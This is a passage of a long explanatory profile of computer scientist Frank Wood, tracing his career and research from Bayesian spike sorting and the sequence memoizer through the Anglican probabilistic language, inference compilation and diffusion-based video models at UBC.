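# Frank Wood: career in Bayesian machine learning, from Brown University to UBC and Inverted AI

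## Who is Frank Wood, and how did he come to study brain recordings?

Frank Wood is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. He works on machine learning, in which programs learn from data, and mostly on methods that attach probabilities to their answers. He is also co-founder and chief executive of Inverted AI, a company that simulates human road users for testing automated vehicles. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment funded by Canada's national AI strategy, at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). His UBC research group, PLAI, lists him as a full professor, but his own UBC home page lists him as an associate professor.

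The dates in this timeline come from the University of British Columbia's *Curriculum Vitae for Faculty Members*, a form that Wood completed in October 2022.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Bachelor's degree in computer science, Cornell University |
| 1996–1997 | Research engineer, Cornell Theory Center |
| 1997–1998 | Research engineer, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
| 1998–2000 | Founder and chief executive, ToFish! |
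| 2001–2002 | Principal engineer, America Online |
| 2002 | Chief executive, Interfolio |
| 2004 and 2007 | Master's degree and PhD in computer science, Brown University |
| 2007–2009 | Postdoctoral fellow, Gatsby Unit, University College London |
| 2009–2012 | Assistant professor, Columbia University |
| 2013–2018 | Associate professor, University of Oxford |
| 2018 onward | UBC; director of Inverted AI from November 2018 |
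| 2019 onward | Canada CIFAR AI Chair |

The last date is in some doubt: according to CIFAR's *Frank Wood*, a profile page, the chair began in 2018.

### From virtual reality to image search

Wood set out to study physics. He wanted to find out how the world worked, he recalled in *Monumental potential*, a 2022 UBC Computer Science interview, and ended up in computer science hoping to build a machine that would understand it. His first papers, from 1995 and 1996, are about computer graphics and virtual reality, and one applies virtual reality to the study of a tropical disease. After his degree he stayed at Cornell for a year as an engineer at the Theory Center, the university's supercomputing centre, then spent a year at Lawrence Berkeley, a US government laboratory in California.

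In 1998 Wood founded ToFish!, a company for content-based image retrieval, which finds pictures by their appearance rather than their captions. According to his University of British Columbia biography, he ran the company and sold it to Time Warner. VentureBeat named America Online (AOL) as the buyer and credited the search engine to Greg Pass, an engineer who later co-founded the search company Summize. AOL and Time Warner merged in January 2001, so the two accounts probably describe the same sale.

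The best guide to what ToFish! worked on is a group of five US patents from 2003 that list Pass and Wood as the inventors. It is an indirect guide because AOL owned the patent described here, but that patent's first filing dates from December 2000, right at the end of Wood's ToFish! years. *Indexing of images and/or text* (Pass and Wood, 2003) starts with a histogram, which counts the pixels of each colour. In its example, a nine-pixel piece of an image has four red pixels, two green and three blue. Very different pictures can contain the same amount of red, so a joint histogram counts combinations of features instead. With three colours and two levels of brightness, there are six combinations, and the picture becomes a list of six numbers. Other features can be added in the same way, such as "texturedness", the number of neighbouring pixels whose intensity differs from a given pixel's by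 more than a fixed amount.

The second half of the invention is an inverted index, the structure behind ordinary text search. For each combination of features, the computer keeps a list of the pictures that contain it. A search can then read only the lists that match the query instead of comparing the query with every stored picture. The same index can hold both words and image features. The patent's number is 6,522,780. Wood's University of British Columbia CV gives it as 6,622,780, which appears to be a misprint.

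Wood worked at AOL until 2002 and was chief executive that year of Interfolio, which handles application files for academics. In the UBC Computer Science interview, he said he spent six years as an entrepreneur before returning to university. Based on the dates in his CV, those six years must include the two laboratory jobs.

### Brown and the people around the thesis

By then Wood had become curious about how the brain works, and at Brown, in Rhode Island, he combined computer science with computational neuroscience. Colleagues turned him towards brain recordings. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric Bayesian Models for Neural Data* (Wood, 2007), he wrote that the work would have had a different topic without Matthew Fellows and Wilson Truccolo, and he thanked the neuroscientist John Donoghue in the same context. He also thanked Stefan Roth for making him mathematically literate again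 after his years in business.

Donoghue wrote three papers with Wood in 2004 and 2005 on recordings from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, but he was not on the thesis committee. Michael Black directed the thesis and co-wrote all three papers. The thesis readers were Tom Griffiths of Berkeley, Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge and John Hughes. Wood's University of British Columbia biography lists Griffiths as a second supervisor alongside Black, though Griffiths was formally a reader. Wood and Griffiths did work closely together, and in 2006 they published a paper with Ghahramani on inferring hidden causes. The thesis's chapter on stroke is based on that paper's method.

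The thesis has two main subjects, sorting the pulses of neurons and finding the hidden causes of stroke symptoms. In both, the statistical difficulty is that an unknown number of unobserved causes produced the data.

### Bayesian inference

Wood's answer rests on Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability for each possible explanation (the prior) and revises it in the light of data (giving the posterior). Bayes' rule governs the revision:

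P(explanation | data) ∝ P(data | explanation) × P(explanation)

Suppose an experimenter thinks an electrode is three times as likely to have picked up one neuron as two, but the recorded pulses are six times as probable if there were two. The odds are then 6 to 3 in favour of two neurons, so the posterior probability of two is 2/3. An experimenter who wants a single best answer would assume two neurons from then on. Wood argued for running any later analysis under both possibilities and averaging the results, with a weight of 2/3 for two neurons and 1/3 for one.

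### Sorting spikes when the number of neurons is unknown

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, called spikes. An electrode in brain tissue usually picks up spikes from several neurons at once. Spike sorting means working out how many neurons the electrode recorded and which one fired each spike. Much of neuroscience depends on it, because many analyses start from a list of when each neuron fired.

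The equipment saves a snippet of the signal whenever the voltage crosses a threshold. In the single-electrode recordings Wood used, each snippet is 40 voltage samples. Pulses from the same neuron look much alike, while those from different neurons tend to differ in shape because the cells are of different types or lie at different distances from the electrode's tip. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, reduces the 40 numbers to two or three that preserve as much of the variation as possible. Each pulse can then be plotted as a point, and the pulses from one neuron form a cloud.

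A Gaussian mixture model describes the plot as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, one per neuron:

p(y) = π₁N(y; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(y; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here y is a pulse, μ and Σ are the centre and spread of a cloud, π is the share of all pulses that the neuron fires, and K is the number of neurons. Given K, a computer can estimate the rest and calculate the probability that a given pulse belongs to each cloud. But K can't be chosen by fit alone, because every extra cloud improves the fit until each pulse has its own. The usual remedy is to penalise complexity, but different penalties can favour different values of K, and this method doesn't show how close the second-best value was.

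Wood turned to the infinite Gaussian mixture model, which Carl Rasmussen had published in 2000. It is a nonparametric Bayesian model, one whose complexity is not fixed in advance and can grow with the data. It allows for infinitely many neurons, of which any finite recording can reveal only a few. Its prior is a rule about how pulses group together. After n pulses, the next one comes

- from a neuron that already has m pulses, with probability m / (n + α);
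- from a neuron not yet seen, with probability α / (n + α).

The number α is called the concentration, and a larger value means more neurons. If α = 1 and there have been nine pulses so far, the tenth comes from a new neuron with probability 1/10 and from a neuron that already has six pulses with probability 6/10. The neurons behind the other three pulses share the remaining 3/10. These probabilities don't yet take the pulse's shape into account. If the shape is 30 times as probable for a new neuron as for the one with six pulses, the odds between those two change from 6 to 1 against the new neuron to 5 to 1 in its favour.

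Under this prior, the expected number of neurons grows with the length of the recording, but more and more slowly. With α = 1, it is about 3 after 10 pulses and 7.5 after 1,000. This assumption does not suit every problem, and Wood noted that models of this family tend to overestimate the number of groups.

No formula gives the posterior over all possible groupings, so the program draws samples from it using Gibbs sampling. It removes one pulse, computes the probability that the pulse belongs to each existing neuron or to a new one, given the labels of all the others, draws a label at random with those probabilities, and moves on to the next pulse. After many passes, this produces a collection of complete sortings in which the more plausible ones appear more often. A pulse in the middle of a cloud has the same label in nearly every sample, while the label of a pulse on a border often changes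 between samples. Wood also developed a version that handles each pulse only once, in order of arrival, aiming to sort pulses during the experiment.

As far as Wood knew, nobody had applied nonparametric Bayesian models to neural data before. By his account, Nguyen and colleagues had already computed a posterior over sortings in 2003 by another method, but they then used only the single most probable sorting.

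### How much do experts disagree, and does it matter?

Wood tested whether people could sort spikes reliably by eye, which would have made all this machinery unnecessary. Five experienced sorters from one laboratory worked through the same 20 channels of recordings from the motor cortex of two monkeys, with standard software and no time limit. They agreed on the number of neurons in only a quarter of the channels, and most of those were easy cases with either no neural activity or very clearly separated neurons. Their totals ranged from 18 to 35 neurons and from 50,796 to 202,351 spikes. The two counts did not rise together, since the person who accepted the fewest spikes found 32 neurons. One of the five had already sorted the channels a month earlier, and found 12% more neurons the second time while accepting 8% fewer spikes.

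With this kind of electrode there is no way to check who was right, so Wood made five artificial channels, each with one simulated neuron among realistic noise. On these channels, the same five people had average error rates of 23% for false positives (noise taken for spikes) and 30% for false negatives (spikes taken for noise). One of them had supplied the sorted data behind the simulation, so the exact rates depend partly on that person's judgement.

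Whether such differences matter depends on how the spikes are used. Wood tested this on neural decoding, which estimates what a person or animal is doing or intending, such as a hand movement, from recorded brain activity. Many neurons in the motor cortex fire fastest when the hand moves in one preferred direction, so the hand's path can be recovered from their firing rates. Wood did this with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the hand's next position from its last one and then corrects the prediction with the latest firing rates. Four experts sorted the spikes in a 96-channel recording of a monkey steering a cursor to targets, and were told to sort for the best decoding. The errors below are mean squared errors over five one-minute stretches.

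| Sorting | Neurons | Error (cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 107 | 11.45 ± 1.39 |
| Expert B | 96 | 16.16 ± 2.38 |
| Expert C | 78 | 13.37 ± 1.52 |
| Expert D | 88 | 12.37 ± 1.22 |
| Random, three groups per channel | 288 | 13.28 ± 1.54 |
| None, one group per channel | 96 | 12.78 ± 1.89 |

The typical error ranged from about 3.4 cm for the best expert to 4.0 cm for the worst, so the choice of sorting did make a difference. Yet the experts' average, about 13.4, was slightly worse than the result of assigning spikes at random, and worse still compared with not sorting. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between test stretches, so it seems safest to conclude that expert sorting brought no measurable benefit on average, but not that it did harm.

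Wood attributed this odd result to the filter, which learns a preferred direction for whatever group of spikes it receives. Splitting one neuron's spikes among several groups therefore does little harm to decoding. Merging neighbouring neurons can even help, because a larger group gives a steadier firing rate. In a second recording, random splits did not worsen decoding until there were about ten groups per channel. So decoding is a rather insensitive test of any spike sorter, including Wood's own.

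He tried the infinite mixture on six channels from each of two recordings. For each channel he drew one sorting from the posterior, then decoded the hand's path. Repeating this gave a range of results, whereas other methods give only one. When the monkey was following a moving target, the new model did as well as the alternatives or better, on average. When the monkey was reaching for a series of targets, an ordinary mixture model with a penalty for complexity scored near the top of the new model's range. Wood wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to make any claims about improved decoding". He instead presented the range as an error bar showing how much uncertainty about the sorting affects the final result. The error bars also need some caution. The one-pass version of the method gave a narrower range than Gibbs sampling, and since both approximate the same posterior, at least one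 of the ranges was the wrong size. Wood could not explain the difference.

The approach is more useful when experimenters would otherwise discard data. A long-term implant may have to stay in place for years, even if its signal is ambiguous. On three of the six channels in the moving-target recording, the human sorter had marked no neurons, but the model found clear signs of more than one neuron on two of those three. Wood acknowledged that the model could not separate overlapping spikes or follow neurons that appear and vanish over months, and that it could assign two spikes to one neuron even when they were too close together for a real neuron to have fired both.

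### Hidden causes of stroke symptoms

In spike sorting, each pulse has one source. A stroke patient may have damage in several places, each of which can produce several symptoms, so Wood needed a different model for the second half of the thesis. Its prior came from Griffiths and Ghahramani and works much like the rule for pulses. If six of the first nine symptoms share a cause, the tenth attaches to that cause with probability 6/10, but it can also attach to other causes and introduce new ones. Each active cause it is attached to makes the symptom more likely. With the settings Wood used for simulated data, a symptom appears 1% of the time with no active cause, 90% with one and 99% with two.

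The data were the symptoms of 50 patients from a stroke databank at Mount Sinai Hospital. Neurologists had identified 14 damage sites among them, but Wood did not give the model this information. The model found somewhat fewer than 14 causes, which is not surprising because only nine of the sites occurred in more than one patient. One cause grouped problems with comprehension, fluency, repetition and naming, a pattern that fits damage to the left temporal lobe. A clinical neurologist found the groupings rather general but not wrongly mixed. The model also separated symptoms of left-sided and right-sided damage, though it had not been set up to do so.

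## What did he work on at the Gatsby Unit, Columbia and Oxford?

Wood was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London from 2007 to 2009. Yee Whye Teh, who had published a nonparametric Bayesian model of language in 2006, supervised him there, according to a biography from Wood's Oxford years on the website of POPL, a programming languages conference. Wood then joined the statistics department at Columbia University in New York, where he stayed on for a few months as a research scientist before moving to Oxford's engineering science department in 2013. According to his University of British Columbia CV, he was also a Turing Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science, from February 2016 until he left Oxford in March 2018.

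In London and New York he mostly designed particular models, each with its own inference algorithm. At Oxford he shifted to building programming languages in which other people could write a model and leave the inference to software.

At the Gatsby Unit he continued working on spike sorting for a while, but text became his main subject. In 2009, his paper with Teh on adapting a language model to a new kind of text won the best paper award at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

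### The sequence memoizer

*A Stochastic Memoizer for Sequence Data* (Wood, Archambeau and colleagues, 2009) introduced a model that predicts the next symbol in a sequence, such as a word, a letter or a DNA base, from all the symbols before it. *The Sequence Memoizer* (Wood, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of why distant context matters. The word after "United" might be "States", "Kingdom" or "Airlines", but "Kingdom" is far more likely if the sentence began by calling cricket and rugby popular sports.

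Most language models of the time predicted the next word from only the last few words. Longer contexts are hard to use because nearly all of them occur once or never. If a context has occurred once, simple counting gives a probability of 1 to the word that followed it and 0 to every other word.

The sequence memoizer assumes that what follows a context resembles what follows the same context without its oldest symbol. "In the United States of" should behave much like "the United States of", and that much like "United States of". The probability of a symbol s after a context u is

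P(s | u) = [N(s) − d·M(s) + d·M·P(s | u′)] / N

Here N is the number of times the context has occurred, N(s) is the number of times s followed it, and u′ is the context without its oldest symbol. Each discount subtracts d, a number between 0 and 1, from a count. M(s) is the number of discounts subtracted from the count of s, and M is the total for all symbols. In the simplest case, M(s) is 1 for every symbol that has followed the context, so M is the number of different symbols that have followed it.

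Suppose a context has occurred four times, followed three times by "a" and once by "b", and the discount is 0.5. If the shorter context gives "a" a probability of 0.4, the longer one gives it

(3 − 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.725

Simple counting would give 0.75. The difference is larger for "b", whose probability drops from 0.25 to 0.15 if the shorter context gives it 0.1. The remaining 0.125 goes to symbols that have never followed this context, which simple counting would give a probability of zero. The shorter context's probabilities come from the same formula, and so on down to the empty context.

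With every M(s) set to 1, this is interpolated Kneser–Ney smoothing, a standard method. The sequence memoizer starts from those values, then uses Gibbs sampling to average over other possible ones. Its prior, the Pitman–Yor process, generalises the one in Wood's spike sorter by adding a discount, which makes it favour a few very common symbols and many rare ones. English has this pattern, since the 200 most common words make up over half of a large body of text.

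When the context length is unlimited, a text of T symbols contains up to about T²/2 contexts. The team put the number at 8.2 × 10¹³ for some 13 million words of the *New York Times*. Most of these contexts are redundant. In the string 0110, for example, the context 11 occurs only as the end of 011, so a separate entry for it adds nothing. Because the model uses Pitman–Yor processes, the program can skip such an entry without approximation by multiplying the discounts on either side of it. Discounts of 0.8 and 0.9, for instance, become a single discount of 0.72. The resulting tree has at most twice as many nodes as the text has symbols.

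The sequence memoizer predicted text well for its time, as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of guesses a model needs per word. On a standard collection of Associated Press news, it scored 96.9, the lowest perplexity the team knew of in 2009. A similar model limited to three words of context scored 101.9. The advantage of unlimited context was modest, and on *New York Times* text it shrank as the limited model's context grew. Memory use was a stronger reason to choose the sequence memoizer, because the limited model needed a larger tree once its context exceeded about five words. By 2011 the published comparison also included a neural network that scored 83.9. It learned how words relate to one another, which the sequence memoizer wasn't designed to do, and neural networks have since taken over language modelling.

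A model that predicts well can also compress well, because likely symbols can have short codes. On the Calgary corpus, a benchmark of 14 files, Wood and colleagues calculated an average of 1.89 bits per byte for their model, compared with 1.93 for the best rival they listed and 2.61 for the common program gzip. On a 100 MB extract from Wikipedia, their model gave a compressed size of 20.80 MB, compared with 16.23 MB for the best known compressor.

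At Columbia, Wood tried to keep the model from growing with its data. In *Forgetting Counts*, Bartlett, Pfau and Wood (2010) kept memory constant by retaining only an informative part of the data, accepting that the estimates might never converge on the right answer. His other projects there included assigning diagnosis codes to medical records.

The idea behind the name "memoizer" came from probabilistic programming, Wood's next subject. Memoizing a function ordinarily means storing its answers so that the computer doesn't have to work them out again. Wood's team borrowed a random version from Church, a probabilistic programming language that Noah Goodman, Vikash Mansinghka and others published in 2008. When a program calls a function memoized this way again with the same input, it may get an old answer or a new one.

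### Writing a model as a program

Probabilistic programming means writing a statistical model as a program with random choices and letting general software infer those choices from observed data. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018), a textbook that Wood co-wrote, explains why this is useful in practice. Statisticians improve a model by revising it repeatedly, and each revision used to require the painful work of writing another inference algorithm. Wood and his co-authors compare their aim with the tools that calculate gradients automatically, which they believe largely set off the rapid progress of deep learning.

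A probabilistic language adds two instructions to an ordinary one. "Sample" draws a random value, and "observe" states that a random value turned out a certain way. The textbook starts with a coin of unknown bias. With three flips, the program is:

1. Sample the coin's probability of heads, x, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Observe heads, three times.
3. Report x.

The program describes how the data arise, and inference works backwards from the three heads to x. This case is simple enough to solve by hand. The prior density is 1 everywhere and the probability of three heads is x³, so the posterior density is 4x³ and its mean is 0.8. The mean is lower than the observed proportion of heads, which is 1, because three flips are too few to outweigh the prior completely. The posterior can also be used to calculate other quantities, such as the probability that x is above 0.7, which is 1 − 0.7⁴,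 or about 0.76.

Most programs have no such formula, because Bayes' rule requires a sum over every way the program could have run. The textbook's example is a Captcha, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A program can easily draw one at random, but recovering the text from the picture by trying every possible string takes time that grows exponentially with the string's length. The software has to sample instead, using a method that works for any program a user might write.

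### Anglican

Wood's answer was Anglican, a language that Wood, van de Meent and Mansinghka (2014) presented in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Programming Inference*. It runs many copies of a program side by side, each making its own random choices. At an "observe" instruction, every copy stops and is weighted by the probability it gave to the observed value. Anglican then draws a new set of copies from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so copies that predicted the data badly tend to be dropped and those that predicted it well tend to be duplicated. The new copies continue from where the old ones stopped.

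If three copies of the coin program have drawn biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the first head gives them weights equal to those biases, which add up to 1.6. Each place in the new set therefore goes to the first copy with probability 12.5%, to the second with 31.25% and to the third with 56.25%. This technique is called sequential Monte Carlo or particle filtering, and Wood and Griffiths had already used it in 2006 for a particular nonparametric model.

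The technique has a weakness in the coin example because the program draws the bias only once, at the start. Resampling can duplicate the original three values but never produce a fourth, and after enough flips all the copies will probably have the same bias. Anglican therefore repeats the whole procedure many times, and in each round it keeps one run from the previous round among the new copies. This is a form of particle Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that other statisticians had published in 2010. Over many rounds, the retained runs approximate the posterior.

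Earlier software of this kind usually changed one random choice at a time, ran the program again and then accepted or rejected the change. Wood and colleagues compared this method with Anglican's on four small programs, running each 25 times with 100 copies. Anglican's method approached the right answer faster on two of them. One tracked a hidden state through 16 measurements, and the other grouped ten numbers into an unknown number of clusters. The clustering program uses a one-dimensional model related to the one in Wood's spike sorter, and in Anglican it takes about twenty lines with no inference code. On a third program the methods performed alike. The fourth could make a long series of random draws and reject them, and they suspected that the older method might be faster there.

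Anglican's users still had to give some thought to inference. The method works best when observations come as early in the program as possible, because bad copies are then dropped before they use much computing time. When the team reordered the lines of the tracking program without changing its meaning, the older method did better on the worst orderings. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) credits Anglican as the first probabilistic language to adopt particle-based inference and calls it perhaps the most sophisticated in that respect. It adds that such methods need many samples and so tend to take more computing time than the alternatives.

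### The Oxford group

Jan-Willem van de Meent, who had worked with Wood at Columbia, was a postdoctoral fellow with him at Oxford from 2013 to 2016. David Tolpin, another postdoctoral fellow, spent 15 months there in 2014 and 2015, and according to the textbook, his work decisively shaped Anglican's design. The later version of the language, which compiles programs instead of interpreting them line by line, ran 10 to 100 times faster than the original.

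Brooks Paige took a master's degree with Wood at Columbia and followed him to Oxford for a doctorate. According to Paige's home page, his thesis was about sequential Monte Carlo and its use for general inference in probabilistic programs. *A Compilation Target for Probabilistic Programming Languages* (Paige and Wood, 2014) describes their language, Probabilistic C. It copies the running program itself using "fork", the standard operating-system command for this, so an ordinary C compiler can handle the language.

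Hongseok Yang, a programming languages researcher, worked with Wood on what probabilistic programs mean mathematically and co-wrote the textbook. Yang, van de Meent, Mansinghka and Wood developed another particle method in *Particle Gibbs with Ancestor Sampling for Probabilistic Programs* (2015). Its acknowledgements list support for Wood and Mansinghka from DARPA, the US military's research agency, through its Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning programme. Wood's University of British Columbia CV gives the grant as $300,000 a year from 2014 to 2018, with Goodman as principal investigator and Wood as a co-investigator. The CV also lists a 2015 tutorial on probabilistic programming at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which Wood says over two thousand people attended.

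### Inference compilation

Anglican starts inference from scratch each time it receives new data, which is acceptable for a single analysis but not for thousands of similar ones. In a test by Wood's group, an earlier sampling method took minutes to read one Captcha and then had to start again for the next. *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2016; published at AISTATS 2017) describes a method that does most of the computation in advance. Inference compilation trains a neural network on a probabilistic program's own simulated output, so that later inference on real data is fast. Tuan Anh Le was Wood's doctoral student, and Atılım Güneş Baydin was a postdoctoral fellow in the group.

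To make the training data, the computer runs the program with every "observe" replaced by "sample", so the program generates the observations as well as the hidden values. Each run yields a pair (x, y) of hidden values and the data they produced. For the coin, a pair might be a bias of 0.63 and the flips heads, tails, heads. For Captchas, it is a string and its distorted picture. Nobody has to label the data, and the computer can generate new pairs without limit, so the network doesn't train repeatedly on one finite set and cannot overfit to it.

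The network takes in y and produces a probability distribution q over the hidden values. Training adjusts its parameters φ to reduce the loss

L(φ) = E[−log q(x | y; φ)]

This loss is the average, over pairs from the program, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true hidden values. It favors probabilities that match how often each answer is correct. Suppose a smudged letter could be B or R, and each is correct for half of the pictures like it. A network that gives both letters 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. A network that gives B 0.99 has a loss of almost zero when the letter is B but 4.6 when it is R, an average of 2.3. If the network is flexible enough, its loss is lowest when it outputs the exact posterior.

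No real network gets all the way there, so Le and colleagues used its output only as a proposal. The software draws hidden values from q and gives each draw the weight

w = p(x) p(y | x) / q(x | y)

If the network proposes B 80% of the time when the two letters are equally probable, 100 draws contain about 80 Bs and 20 Rs. Each R therefore receives four times the weight of each B, so that the two letters have about the same total weight. This correction works less well if the network almost never proposes R, because the result then depends on a few draws with very large weights.

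Reweighting also can't repair a program that describes the world badly, as the Captcha experiments showed. On pictures generated by the programs themselves, the system read between 91.0% and 99.9% correctly, depending on the style, in under a tenth of a second each. On 500 real Captchas each from Wikipedia and Facebook, it at first read fewer than 10% correctly. After several rounds of adjusting the assumed font sizes and noise, it reached 81% on Wikipedia's and 42% on Facebook's. The paper mentions no other real Captchas, so the adjustments may have inflated the final rates on these test sets. The rates were still far above the 1% at which security researchers consider a Captcha broken. Le and colleagues concluded that the danger was no longer overfitting to the data but overfitting to the model, and advised making a model too broad rather than too narrow.

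On 21 June 2017 Wood took this message to PLDI, a major conference on programming languages, in an invited talk called *Probabilistic Programming and Inference Compilation*, subtitled "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Deep Networks". The subtitle joked about a serious disagreement. The textbook describes Bayesian machine learning and deep learning as opposing camps on whether reasoning machines need probabilities. The talk is a convenient date for his public embrace of deep networks, but he and Paige had already presented neural networks for inference at a workshop in 2015.

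### A particle-physics simulator as a probabilistic program

Inference compilation needs only a program that makes random choices, and many scientific simulators already do this. Rewriting a large simulator in Anglican was not feasible, but *Etalumis* (Baydin, Shao and colleagues, 2019) showed how to use one without rewriting it. The collaborators included CERN, Intel and Lawrence Berkeley, where Wood had been an engineer two decades earlier. He had moved to UBC by the time the paper appeared, but Intel had been funding his work on inference compilation for physics since 2017.

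The team tested its method on Sherpa, a simulator of particle collisions with nearly a million lines of C++. They studied the tau lepton, a short-lived particle whose decays help physicists investigate the Higgs boson. A detector records only the products of the decay, so physicists have to infer which sequence of events produced the signals. Whenever Sherpa needs a random number, it now requests one from separate inference software, which chooses the number and records where in the code the request came from. The simulator's structure does not change. Because each random choice corresponds to a known place in the code, physicists can read the result as a series of physical events, which an ordinary classifier would not give them.

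The team trained the network on 1,024 machines of the Cori supercomputer, with 32,768 processor cores in all, and reached 450 trillion arithmetic operations a second. They also ran a slower sampler with stronger statistical guarantees as a reference, which had to discard about a million simulator runs before its samples became usable. The program had about 25,000 hidden random choices, and Baydin and colleagues described their inference as the largest yet in a general-purpose probabilistic language. The paper was a finalist for best paper at the 2019 Supercomputing conference.

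Sherpa also contains loops that keep drawing random values until one is acceptable, which inference compilation handles poorly. The weights can then have infinite variance, so a few extreme draws may dominate the answer however many samples the computer takes. A 2020 abstract on Wood's UBC publications page describes the problem and a new estimator with provably finite variance. In another 2020 paper, Wood and four co-authors changed the network's design because the original could miss connections between random choices made far apart in a run.

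## What has he done at UBC, and how does he define an intelligent agent?

Wood joined UBC as a tenured associate professor on 16 April 2018, according to his UBC CV. In March 2021 he also became a special adviser on research and industry partnerships. He was still an associate professor in October 2022, but his UBC profile page, *Frank Donald Wood*, now gives his rank as professor.

Sources give different dates for his Canada CIFAR AI Chair, probably because CIFAR awarded it in 2018 and he took it up at Mila, the Montreal institute, the following spring. CIFAR dates the appointment to 2018 and a renewal to 2024. His CV lists him as holding the chair at Mila from May 2019, but its list of grants shows CIFAR funding of $110,000 a year starting in 2018. He has since moved the chair to Amii, which his 2026 papers list as an affiliation.

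At UBC he leads the Pacific Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (PLAI), whose people page lists nine doctoral students. Six of them work on autonomous vehicles and hold fellowships with Inverted AI through Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that funds research with companies.

### From written models to learned ones

Inference compilation, the method from Wood's Oxford years, works only as well as the handwritten program it relies on. A deep generative model replaces that program with a neural network that learns from many examples how to produce new ones like them. This helps with things that are very hard to describe in code, such as the view from a moving car.

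Much of the group's recent work uses diffusion models, which learn by removing noise. In training, the computer takes a real picture x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing but noise. The network receives x and the noise level and estimates ε. If a is 0.64, a pixel with value 0.5 and a noise value of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network correctly estimates the noise value as −1, the original pixel value can be calculated as (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. To make a new picture, the computer starts with pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each of many steps.

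### Generating long videos in pieces

The frames of a video have to agree with one another, but a diffusion model can process only a few at a time. In *Flexible Diffusion Modeling of Long Videos*, Harvey, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2022) wanted to generate videos of hundreds or thousands of frames while processing at most 20 at once. The simplest method is to generate ten frames from the previous ten and repeat, but anything that happened earlier is lost. In videos of a walk through a maze, a wall could change colour after the camera had turned away from it for a while.

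Harvey and colleagues trained one network to generate any set of frames from any other set, as long as the two together stayed within the limit. They chose both sets at random during training, so they could later try different orders of generating frames without retraining the network. In one order, the network first generates ten frames spaced evenly across the missing stretch, then fills the gaps using the nearest finished frames on both sides. In another, it moves forward ten frames at a time, using five recent frames and five from the opening of the video.

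The table compares these orders with a rival method that uses two networks. The first three numeric columns give the Fréchet video distance, which is lower when the generated videos are more like real ones. The last column gives the share of speed estimates in the driving videos that were impossibly high, a sign that the car had jumped to another part of town.

| Method | Mazes | Minecraft | Driving | Jumps |
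|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten frames from the last ten | 86.4 | 281 | 222 | 0.51% |
| Five recent frames, five early ones | 64.5 | 267 | 213 | 0.47% |
| Spread out, then fill the gaps | 53.1 | 275 | 120 | 3.28% |
| Rival method, two networks | 66.7 | 271 | 169 | 16.9% |

No order was best for everything. Filling the gaps worked well in the mazes, where the network has to use frames from much earlier, but it made the car jump more often in the driving videos. Moving steadily forward avoided most jumps but left the car waiting at traffic lights for unrealistically long times. A network trained only to continue from the last ten frames scored 234 on the Minecraft videos, better than the flexible network achieved with any order, but it scored only 82.0 in the mazes.

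The longest videos ran for 25 minutes, about 15,000 frames, and the team saw no decline in quality. But the driving videos measured only 128 by 128 pixels, and all showed one small simulated town whose layout the network could memorise. Generation was also slow, taking about 16 minutes for a 300-frame video. At that rate, a 25-minute video would take about 13 hours. *Semantically Consistent Video Inpainting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) still treats the limit on frames as inherent in video diffusion models.

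### Why diffusion models produce new pictures

In 2026 Wood's group published work on a basic puzzle about diffusion models: a model that always made the best estimate of a clean picture from a noisy one could only reproduce its training pictures. That estimate comes from Bayes' rule. Each training picture is a possible explanation of the noisy picture, with the same prior probability, and the posterior gives more weight to those that resemble it. The best estimate is the weighted average of the training pictures.

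Real networks produce new pictures, so they must depart from the ideal, and they do so in much the same way as one another. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) point out in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* that networks with different designs often turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture, even if they learned from separate parts of a collection.

One explanation is that the networks in effect compare pictures region by region. If the training set has only two pictures of two pixels each, one black (0, 0) and one white (1, 1), then a noisy picture (0, 1) is equally far from both as a whole, and the weighted average is grey (0.5, 0.5). If each pixel is compared separately, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate is about (0.12, 0.88), which is close to a half-black, half-white picture that was never in the training set.

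Niedoba and colleagues showed that several earlier approximations of this kind are special cases of one formula, which gives every pixel a weight that sets how much it counts in the comparison. The earlier methods used only weights of 0 and 1, so a pixel was either inside a patch or outside it. Niedoba and colleagues allowed weights in between and fitted them to the output of a real network, which reduced the error of all three methods they tried. They then added mirrored and synthetic pictures to the training set of one such method, and its samples came closer to those of real diffusion models on three collections of images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

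*Integration Matters* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more practical problem, that diffusion models break rules their training examples always obey. One of its tests uses bouncing balls that must not collide. A training example with a little noise added still nearly obeys the rule, so the network is hardly trained to repair violations. But when it generates from pure noise, each step builds on the errors of earlier steps. Correcting the balls during generation can prevent collisions, but in one existing method it made them jitter. Liang and colleagues instead ran the whole generation process during training, measured the violations in the final result and adjusted the network through all the steps that produced it. This reduced violations while keeping sample quality competitive, for both the balls and traffic scenes.

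### PLAICraft

The 2022 video model learned from frames alone, without the steering or key presses that had produced them. Harvey and colleagues suggested adding actions and sound. *PLAICraft* (He, Wojciechowska and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records both from people playing Minecraft, a game without a set goal in which players explore, dig, build and fight in a world made of blocks.

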